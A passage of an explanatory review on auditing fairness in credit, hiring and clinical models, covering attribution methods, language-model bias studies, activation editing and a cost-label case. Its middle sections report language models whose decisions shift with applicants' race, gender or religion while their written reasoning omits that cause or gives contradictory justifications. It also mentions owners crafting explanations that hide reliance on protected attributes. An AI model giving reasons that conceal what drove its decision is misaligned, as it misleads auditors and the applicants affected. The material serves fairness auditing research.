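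The later result is a good reason to distrust a single overall figure, but weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems, because Giudici and Neelakantan trained a separate forest for each loan size. The 3 percent and the 91 percent therefore describe different models, and the forest trained on all loans may not rely on race for large ones.

The percentages are also fragile. Agarwal and colleagues, whose method Giudici and Neelakantan followed, added up each input's signed attributions across all applicants and compared the sizes of the totals. As in the postcode example, signed attributions largely cancel when summed over everyone, so the totals may be mostly noise. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation after balancing the data differently, by duplicating some declined loans as well as discarding approved ones. The logistic regression's weight on race rose from 0.36 to 0.45,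 but by their method, race's share of the attribution would have fallen from 33 to 17 percent. The total for the loan's purpose went from 467 to −17,691, although its weight hardly changed.

The models may not even predict refusals. Both studies describe a declined loan as one that satisfied the loan guarantors but not the lender. However, Agarwal and colleagues took these cases from a category of loans "approved but not accepted", which in the mortgage data normally means that the applicant turned down the lender's offer. If so, the attributions concern which applicants reject offers, and are little evidence of how lenders treat them.

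*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) avoids some of these problems. Atif and Giudici trained four kinds of model on mortgage data without race, then used race only to test whether prediction errors were distributed equally across groups. All four models failed the test. When they removed inputs to see how each affected the disparity, they found no single input or algorithm that accounted for it. They also cite Hurlin and colleagues, who found that dropping a suspicious input and retraining may not restore fairness, because correlated inputs can take its place. An auditor who finds a large attribution for postcode may therefore not fix the disparity by removing it.

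### Why attributions can mislead

An attribution depends on the baseline. If the invented lender compared applicants with a postcode index of zero instead of 0.5, the applicant at 0.2 would get +0.6 instead of −0.9, and the same postcode would seem to have helped. The gap between the groups would still be 1.8, because everyone's attribution would rise by 1.5. But in nonlinear models, the baseline can also change how much of a gap each input appears to explain.

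Shapley values also depend on how correlated inputs are treated. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, define them using a different *v*(*S*), in which the unknown inputs take values typical of people who share the known ones. Suppose that the lender lists race as an input but gives it no weight, and that everyone in group A has a postcode index of exactly 0.8 and everyone in group B exactly 0.2. Race then reveals the index, so the two inputs split the credit, and each receives 0.45 for an applicant in group A. Under the earlier definition, race would receive nothing. Both results are correct, but the first describes what race predicts and the second describes what the lender's formula uses. An auditor who doesn't know which definition the software uses could wrongly clear the model or wrongly conclude that it uses race.

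Other choices of method can change the result just as much. Agarwal and colleagues applied two measures based on Shapley's formula to the same logistic regression. One ranked race first and the other ranked it third, and the correlation between their rankings of all seven inputs was only 0.04.

Retraining a model can also reverse the ranking of its inputs. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give the example of annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which are usually strongly correlated in lending data. If a lender trains the same model 20 times with different random starting points, income may rank first in about half of the runs and the debt ratio in the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

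They prove that no method can fully avoid this problem. When two inputs are similar enough, equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model cannot also be stable across models. The only way to avoid this conflict is to declare a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models reduces reversals to below 1 percent but produces such ties.

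Caraker and colleagues conclude that using SHAP to search for proxies is unreliable when inputs are correlated. That seems too strong if an auditor only wants to know what one model does, since the attributions may describe that model correctly. But the auditor's findings may not hold for the version the lender trains next month. It may be safer to judge related inputs together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes attributing outputs to groups of inputs instead.

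The most widely applicable theorem, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average. When a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, a linear method gives each input the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to an input along a path from the baseline to the case being explained.

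People often use these numbers to judge whether a model responds to an input, or whether raising the input would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, such judgements may be no better than random guesses. This is because the attribution combines the model's behaviour near the applicant with its behaviour far away, at the baseline. For example, a score might rise steeply up to a postcode index of 0.6 and stay flat above it. An applicant at 0.8 would get a large attribution, even though a small change in the index would make no difference. Another score might be rising steeply at 0.8 but equal the average there, which would give an attribution of zero.

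The theorem allows for exceptions, such as linear models, and real networks might have been simple enough for the theorem not to apply. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

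An investigator with access to the model can instead vary the input and see how the score changes. This takes many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, to test whether a model responds to ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of the cases where it does, without false alarms, as long as the output never changes too abruptly. Counterfactual explanations address the question more directly than attributions do, because they state a change that would alter the decision.

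Comparing postcode attributions by group is still valid despite the theorem, because completeness guarantees that the group differences across all inputs add up to the gap in scores. But the theorem undermines the inference that changing the input with the largest difference would close the gap.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

So far the auditor has known to suspect postcode. Models can also learn spurious cues, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task. Like the asthma pattern, these cues can go undetected in ordinary accuracy tests because the test data often contain them too, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes.

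Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted spurious cues in training images. They trained models to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, and stamped a hospital's tag on the images of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. A model counted as relying on a cue if adding it to other images switched the prediction to the category paired with that cue more than 85 percent of the time. For the sound comparison models, the figure had to be below 10 percent.

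The researchers then examined attribution maps, which show how much each pixel mattered. When an image contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it. On a scale where 1 means the map marks only the tag, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the hand X-rays. But they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for sound models that ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence of a fault. The maps were poor at revealing reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. On images without the tag, which might be the only ones an unsuspecting engineer inspects, the maps showed no clear sign of a fault.

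Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some received a warning about possible spurious cues. Among those without the warning, the median rating for faulty models was 3 out of 5 with each of three kinds of explanation, compared with 4 without any explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the models. The warning did not change the median for people who saw attribution maps. The median fell to 2 only for people using a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, which requires the user to think of the right concept first.

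*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal unknown cues if researchers compare explanations from contaminated and clean models. But an auditor seldom has a clean version of a lender's model.

Attributions work better when testers know which part of the input to check. In *ViG-Bias* (2024), the heatmaps for a hair-colour classifier fell on the face instead of the hair in photographs that went against the bias in its training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a test with a patch planted in the training images. As the patch became more common, more of the strongest attributions fell inside it. Planted cues may be easier to find than real ones, and *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises earlier tests on text for planting only extreme cues.

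Newer methods look for patterns across many cases. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that most checks examine one image at a time. It proposes dividing images into blocks and testing whether different models rank the blocks differently across a whole dataset. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) comes closer to finding a cue that nobody has named. Its method applies to models that combine images and text, and flags predictions that rely unusually heavily on one of the two. When the researchers planted a line beginning "Site:" in the text accompanying chest X-rays, the text's share of the attribution rose from 41 to 73 percent. At one setting the method detected 81 percent of the planted text cues, with false alarms in 4 to 7 percent of cases. But the method identifies unusual predictions by comparing them with a reference population. A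 proxy such as postcode affects nearly every applicant, so a model's reliance on it would probably look normal.

### Worse explanations for some groups

An explanation method can describe a model accurately for one group and poorly for another. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity, which is how often a simple explanatory model gave the same prediction as the opaque model it was meant to explain. Their four datasets covered income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending.

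When the opaque model was a neural network, LIME's fidelity differed by 21 percentage points between men and women in the income data. In the bar exam data, its fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21 points below average. The gaps in the other two datasets were under 3 points. SHAP showed no gaps when it used all of the model's inputs, because its attributions add up to the output by construction. Gaps appeared when its explanations included fewer inputs, as developers often choose to keep them short. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

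Unequal fidelity can distort an audit. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the gap in approval rates implied by an explanatory model differs from the real gap by exactly the difference between the model's average errors for the two groups. If a lender approves group A more often than group B, an explanatory model that is right about group A but overstates group B's approval rate by 5 points will make the gap look 5 points smaller than it is. This can happen by accident, but Popoola and Sheppard's survey also cites evidence that a model's owner can produce explanations that hide reliance on a protected attribute.

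Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the gaps in three of the four datasets by retraining LIME's linear models with more emphasis on the cases the models had got wrong. Giving each group equal numbers in the training data for explanatory decision trees mostly did not help. In their simulation of a law school admissions officer who relies on such explanations, with about 60,000 applicants a year, unequal fidelity alone led to more than 200 wrong decisions. That figure is only illustrative, because the assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from studies of a different task.

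Similar gaps occur in language models. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six attribution methods on five such models, partly with pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. For every method, they found statistically significant differences between male and female sentences in how faithful, stable and simple the explanations were. The differences persisted when the researchers trained the models only on balanced data, so they attribute the gaps mainly to the explanation methods. With more than 1,600 pairs in a dataset, though, even a small difference can be significant.

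*Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) found that models screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, produced similar attribution maps across ethnic groups even though their accuracy varied. The comparison included only patients whom the models had classified correctly, so it did not cover the errors that made accuracy unequal. An auditor who saw only those maps would have had no reason to suspect that the models were less accurate for some groups.

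*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) shows how explanations written by language models can be less faithful for some groups than for others. The models made certain mistakes whenever particular input values appeared, whatever the person's group, but those values were more common in some groups. Disclosing a protected attribute, by contrast, mainly changed which inputs the explanations mentioned and how positive they sounded.

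## Bias in language models: stated reasons and internal representations

Employers have begun to screen job applicants with language models, and banks are exploring them for credit decisions. These models read a résumé or a loan file as running text, so the clues to an applicant's race may be spread across a name, a college and a club membership instead of contained in one input that feature attribution could score. But language models can also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. It looks like the explanation that opaque credit models don't give auditors. An auditor who suspects that race affected a decision might read the chain of thought to check.

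### Reasons that omit the cause

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that such a check would miss. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if changing it alters decisions more often in one direction than in the other, by more than chance would explain, and if the factor appears as a justification in the model's reasoning in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changes. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, and leave it to users to judge whether a particular shift is unfair.

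Their test uses pairs of applications. A language model reads 30 applications for each task and proposes factors that could matter, such as gender or the formality of the writing. For each factor, a language model then writes two versions of an application that ideally differ in that factor alone, and the model under test decides on both. Pairs that get the same decision twice reveal nothing. Suppose that, out of *N* pairs, the model approves *n*₊ applications only in the version with the factor and *n*₋ only in the version without it. The effect on the approval rate is

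(*n*₊ − *n*₋) / *N*.

If only chance were at work, *n*₊ and *n*₋ would be about equal. McNemar's test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Another language model checks whether the reasoning given for the changed decisions mentions the factor.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of 2,500 loan applications, which differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision differed between versions, only 12.4 percent of the responses cited religion. In one pair with identical finances, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it rejected one version, and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved the other. Either explanation would look sensible to a reviewer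 who saw only that one.

The table shows how many of the seven models had an unverbalized bias of each kind.

| Task | Applications | Favouring women | Favouring racial or ethnic minorities | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish ability (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | English proficiency (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | – |

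The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points, and none of the gender or race effects favoured men or the majority. Some of the other factors could be legitimate. For example, a lender might defend a preference for clear English, but that preference should then appear in the reasoning.

A model can also score well on this test by mentioning demographic factors often. This is largely why Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalized biases in admissions. Its reasoning cited one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it would note an applicant's background and then call it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The automatic checker tended to count such remarks as citing the factor. If the decisions still shifted with race, a reviewer who believed the disclaimer would be as misled as one who read nothing about race.

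To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85 percent of the secret biases and never flagged an open one as secret. However, it can test only factors that a language model proposes. The rewriting also sometimes changes more than it should, which led the team to discard 42 percent of the proposed factors.

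In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) searched the reasoning of three commercial models in hiring tests where interview rates differed significantly by race or gender, and found no mention of either. They then examined a version of Claude 4 Sonnet that its developer had trained to reason. Changing the applicant's apparent race or gender reversed the model's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned this influence.

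Asking a model for reasons does not reliably make its decisions fairer. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés in Singapore and found that requiring a rationale could increase bias in some of them. An auditor should therefore not treat a rationale that omits race as evidence for or against racial bias, and should compare decisions on paired applications instead.

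### Who gains and who loses

The consistent advantage for women and minorities may surprise readers who expect models to copy the prejudices in their training data. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found the same pattern in a much larger study, with one important exception. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated candidates with known skills, education and experience, and stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status in the résumé. The models chose between two candidates 400 times per occupation. Because the researchers knew every candidate's qualifications, they could use a regression to separate the effect of qualifications on the decision from the effect of identity.

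Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones. They chose disabled candidates 6 percent less often than candidates without a disability. In 100 choices between otherwise identical candidates, the models would pick a woman over a man about 53 times, and a disabled candidate over one without a disability about 48 times. Being a woman helped about as much as an extra year of education.

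Wang and colleagues compared these results with a meta-analysis of 169 experiments in which researchers sent employers matched applications. The figures for the models differ slightly from those above because they are averages of separate estimates for each model.

| Comparison | Language models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men | +13% | +4% |
| Black relative to white candidates | +9% | −32% |
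| Disabled relative to non-disabled candidates | −6% | −41% |

On these figures, a disabled applicant would fare better with a model than with a typical employer, though the comparison is rough. Employers in such experiments can respond to both applicants or to neither, and often have to infer race from a name. The models had to pick one of two candidates and were given each candidate's race explicitly.

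Forced choices can also create gaps between groups. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 paired comparisons in which a standard forced-choice format made one group's selection rate appear to be only 0.39 times the other's. The gap came from the format and the order of the candidates, not from bias against a group. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and controlled for it in their regression, which addresses the effect of position but perhaps not every effect of the format.

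Newer models may treat men and women more equally. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 13 models on résumé screening. The gender gap was 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, but between 0.1 and 0.7 points for the four models released in 2026. The gap for one of these, GPT-5.4-mini, was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The direction of bias can also depend on the country and the groups. In the Singapore study, résumés that suggested a Chinese or Caucasian man did systematically better than those that suggested a Malay or Indian woman. The researchers had removed explicit identifiers, but the models could infer ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies. A company that relied on American tests could miss this bias.

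### What post-training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then post-train it on selected examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and respects human preferences. Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with the same models before post-training. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large.

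These multiples are less alarming than they sound, because the earlier versions hardly responded to anything in a résumé and post-training also multiplied the weights on qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5. Relative to qualifications, gender and race therefore became somewhat more important, while disability became less important. Post-training still widened the gap between otherwise equal candidates, which is what matters to the candidate who is turned down.

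Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the disability penalty in Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. In the safety-related part of its post-training data, 4.6 percent of examples mentioned disability, slightly below the shares that mentioned gender and race. But examples that argued for equal standing were 34 percent rarer for disability than for gender, and 40 percent rarer than for race. This shortage is a plausible explanation for the penalty, but the researchers did not test it by retraining the model on more balanced data.

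They also looked for a matching change in the model's internal activations. They changed one label on a candidate, such as disability status, and recorded how the activations changed at each layer, or stage of the calculation. They measured how far this change pointed towards choosing that candidate. By the last layer, post-training shifted the measure by +0.27 for women and +0.44 for Black candidates, but by −0.08 for disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was slightly positive but still the smallest of the three. Disability also had the lowest average in the two other models they checked.

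The last-layer result adds little to the hiring results, because the model computes its choice almost directly from that layer's activations. The differences in earlier layers are more informative because they suggest that post-training changed how the model processes these labels well before it produces an answer. A developer might therefore be able to intervene in those layers.

### Editing a direction for race or gender

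Karvonen and Marks showed that written instructions were unreliable, then intervened in activations. They changed the names on 111 real information technology résumés to suggest different races and genders. When the prompts were simple and told the models not to discriminate, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then kept those instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

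All these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's company description was the cause, but removing it made little difference. Other changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. For three commercial models, asking for reasoning before the decision eliminated the racial gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back. An employer who changes a few lines of a tested prompt therefore cannot assume that the result still holds.

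The alternative was to edit the models' activations. A model's activations at one point in the text form a vector, *v*, which is a list of thousands of numbers. If a model represents race consistently, changing an applicant's apparent race should move *v* in roughly the same direction each time. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of invented scenarios to find that direction. They averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each number in the result by how much it usually varies. They then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction, *u*.

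The product ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far a vector extends along *u*. Karvonen and Marks calculated this position for each group's average and took the midpoint, *b*, as neutral. They then replaced each vector *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*.

Suppose activations consist of only two numbers, *u* = (1, 0), and the groups' averages lie at 5 and 1 along *u*, so the midpoint *b* is 3. For an applicant with *v* = (5, 7), ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is 5, which is 2 above the midpoint. Subtracting 2 × (1, 0) gives *v*′ = (3, 7). An applicant from the other group with *v* = (1, 7) also ends up at (3, 7), so the rest of the model can no longer distinguish the two. The second number, which might represent experience, stays the same. But if some information about experience also lay along *u*, the edit would remove that too.

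Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender, at every layer and for every piece of text the model read. In the four open models they tested, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or at a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The directions came from scenarios with no such clue, which suggests they captured something more general than a list of names.

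The midpoint edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. An earlier version, which set the position along *u* to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Where a model had shown no bias, the midpoint edit changed its overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

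Unlike reweighing, this method does not require data on the race of actual applicants, because the directions come from invented scenarios. That could matter to lenders who are not allowed to collect such data, although courts might still object to an edit designed around race. The method requires access to a model's activations, which employers usually lack when they use a commercial model over the internet. Karvonen and Marks studied only race (Black and white candidates) and gender (men and women), so it is unclear whether the edit would help disabled candidates.

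### A latent for Black patients

Researchers who edit a direction must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active units, called latents, that people can try to label. It might also reveal associations that nobody suspected. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to two small versions of Gemma 2 processing hospital discharge notes.

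For each note, Ahsan and Wallace recorded the highest value of each of about 16,000 latents, then trained a logistic regression on these values to predict whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3 percent of the notes mentioned race, yet the most predictive latent alone reached an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Activations can therefore reveal personal data that a note leaves out.

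They then looked at the passages that activated this latent most strongly. These included the words "African American" and conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But the latent also responded to mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. The written reasoning would not have shown a clinician this association.

Labels for latents can be misleading, however. A public database described one latent as responding to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in the hospital notes it responded to replacement heart valves. Ahsan and Wallace therefore relabelled the latents using clinical text.

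To test whether the latent affected decisions, the researchers artificially increased its value and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing the corresponding latents for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The prompt required each response to begin with the patient's race, but the reasoning that followed never gave race as a factor.

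This experiment shows that the latent can change an answer. It is weaker evidence that race caused the change, because the latent also responds to police altercations and gunshot wounds. Increasing it may have made the model represent the patient as violent as well as Black.

Ahsan and Wallace then tried removing the latent by setting it to zero. In a simple test, they asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

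| Condition | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the latent worked better than the instruction each time. Ahsan and Wallace next tested the models on more realistic tasks. The models either read a patient's notes and judged whether they contained evidence of one of these conditions, or read a written case and decided whether the patient should receive pain medication. The texts were identical except for the patient's stated race. Race significantly affected how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no" in all five combinations of model and task. The largest effect was for fibroids, where describing the patient as Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 0.51, which multiplied the odds by about 1.7.

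Removing all the latents related to race, seven in one model and nine in the other, left the gap unchanged in three of the five cases and reduced it by only 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap substantially in four cases. For cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to find evidence of drug abuse in white patients.

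### Why the results differ

Karvonen and Marks found that an internal edit worked where instructions failed, and Ahsan and Wallace found nearly the reverse. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies differ in many ways. Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters and measured interview rates. Ahsan and Wallace used models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and measured log-odds, which can shift without changing any decisions. They also tested their instruction under easier conditions, without the kind of institutional detail that made instructions fail in the hiring study.

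The interventions also differed in that Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace mostly edited only one. Editing five layers did not help, so the number of layers is probably not the whole explanation. The autoencoder itself may be a better explanation, because a few latents might capture the most obvious signs of race while the rest of the information is spread across thousands of others.

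A study of mortgage decisions that tried both approaches on one model supports this idea. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. They calculated a direction from the average difference between the activations, and adding a large multiple of it could reverse the model's decisions. They also searched an autoencoder's latents for the same information, but the latents that differed most between the two sets of names had no recognisable connection with race. They suggest that the information may be too widely distributed for latents to isolate, or that an autoencoder with 16,000 latents may be too small to capture it.

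The clinical tasks may also be inherently harder. An applicant's race has no bearing on whether they can do an IT job, so a developer can erase it with little loss. In medicine, race is statistically related to some conditions, and the words that suggest it often carry facts that a doctor needs. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied clinical notes in which the clues to ethnicity included a patient's need for a Spanish interpreter. In three open models, they found individual neurons associated with race and ethnicity, many of which also responded to countries, languages or surnames. Reversing the effect of these neurons changed some biased predictions, but substantial bias remained.

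If demographic and medical information overlap in this way, removing race could make a model worse at medicine. Ahsan and Wallace add that an auditor who found a clinical latent active would still have to work out whether it was a proxy for race. An auditor of a credit model has the same problem with postcode.

### Removing bias without erasing knowledge

A model that has lost all information about race may be unable to do legitimate tasks, such as noticing that a hospital's data underrepresent Black patients. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether developers can remove stereotypes without removing this kind of information. They asked Gemma 2 9B to match names with races and genders, which requires knowledge of real patterns, and to match 41 professions with races and genders, which invites stereotypes. Then they removed 100 latents per layer and repeated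 the tests. They measured bias by how far the model's answers for each profession departed from an even split between groups.

The results depended heavily on how they chose the latents. Removing those that contributed most to the model's answers in the race-and-name task reduced racial stereotyping of professions by 34.2 percent and accuracy on names by only 2.1 percent. The equivalent edit for gender reduced stereotyping by 6.1 percent and slightly improved accuracy. But removing only the latents that were both influential and correlated with race could increase racial bias by more than 95 percent.

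Methods that worked for race also failed for education. Removing the most influential latents increased bias by 75.5 percent in the model's predictions of how much education a job requires, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Selecting latents by correlation reduced this bias by about 31 percent. Even the successful edit for race increased stereotyping for some professions, including janitors and carpenters. The tests show that autoencoders can sometimes separate a stereotype from the knowledge behind it, and that a developer has to check each edit for harm to other groups and tasks. Because the tests involved matching words, they do not measure how much the edits would change real hiring decisions.

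Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, also found it easier to preserve a model's capability than to make it fair. They worked with small models of up to 3 billion parameters and looked for neurons that responded differently when a word in the prompt changed, for example from "man" to "woman". Switching off at most 40 of these neurons in one model preserved 99.49 percent of its performance on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but bias rose in some cases and fell in others. Their method scored neurons by the size of the difference and ignored its direction, so it switched off both neurons that promoted stereotypes and neurons that counteracted them.

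### When decisions are equal but activations are not

In most of these experiments, researchers started with a measurable bias and tried to remove it, but in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test there was no bias in the decisions. Gemma 3 12B approved 27.3 percent of the 1,500 applications with white-associated names and 27.1 percent of the same applications with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, and these were almost evenly divided, so an auditor who checked only the outcomes would have passed the model.

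The difference between the model's activations for the two sets of names grew from layer to layer but almost vanished in the last one. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied its average by up to 40 and added it to the activations in the middle layers. The model then refused nearly all of the 32 applicants with white-associated names it had previously approved. Pushing applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5 14B, decisions on applications with Black-associated names were easier to change than those on applications with white-associated names.

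Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing decisions alone is insufficient, but their evidence is suggestive at best. The natural difference between the names was only about 1 percent of the size of the activations, so the strongest intervention added a change about 40 percent as large as the activations, something no real application would do. A change that large might disrupt a model regardless of what information the direction carried, although pushing the opposite way had only a weak effect, which suggests that the direction matters.

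Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for hidden differences in how models represent a person's expertise. They found a direction for expertise by subtracting the average activations for statements by novices from those for statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years." Pushing activations away from expertise made all three tested models recommend hiring less often, and pushing them towards it made two of the three recommend hiring more often. In Gemma 2 2B, the hiring rate rose from 49.6 percent to 74.6 percent with a push towards expertise and fell to 24.8 percent with a push away from it.

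They then asked the models work-related questions and mentioned the user's race, gender or income. These details all shifted the models' internal estimates of expertise. Income also affected how complex the answers were, but race and gender had little effect on this. The evidence of hidden bias is therefore strongest for race and gender, where ordinary tests showed almost nothing. However, Fuentes and Mueller are inconsistent about whether those internal differences were statistically significant. In two of the three models, the differences also tended to shrink when the user stated a relevant occupation, as nearly every job applicant does.

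An unequal internal representation should be treated as a reason for further tests rather than as proof of discrimination. Karvonen and Marks found that a company description and a demand for selectivity were enough to produce large gaps in models that had seemed fair, which suggests that the tests should include such details. An auditor can run these tests without access to activations, but needs the employer's actual prompts and has to repeat the tests whenever the employer changes them.

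## What a correct explanation leaves undecided about fairness

Feature attributions can mislead, and a language model's written reasoning can omit the real cause of its decision. Better methods may fix some of these problems, but even a perfectly accurate explanation describes only how a model turns inputs into outputs. The model can still be unfair because its developers trained it to predict the wrong thing. The best-documented case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

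### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs, the quantity it predicted, and its scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' medical records.

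The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The developers had deliberately left race out of the inputs, which came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically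 identified patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The cause was label bias. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs, reasonably assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of costs underestimated Black patients' needs. Because all the patients had insurance, the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to mistrust and discrimination within the health system.

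The algorithm would have passed several standard checks. Its scores were well calibrated for cost: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Black patients made up 12 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those automatically identified, a disparate-impact ratio of about 1.6 in their favour, but they were so much sicker that their share should have been larger still. The fault became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health, which the algorithm did not predict.

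To test the effect of the label, the team trained three new models in the same way, without race, to predict different outcomes. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model rated highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
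| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

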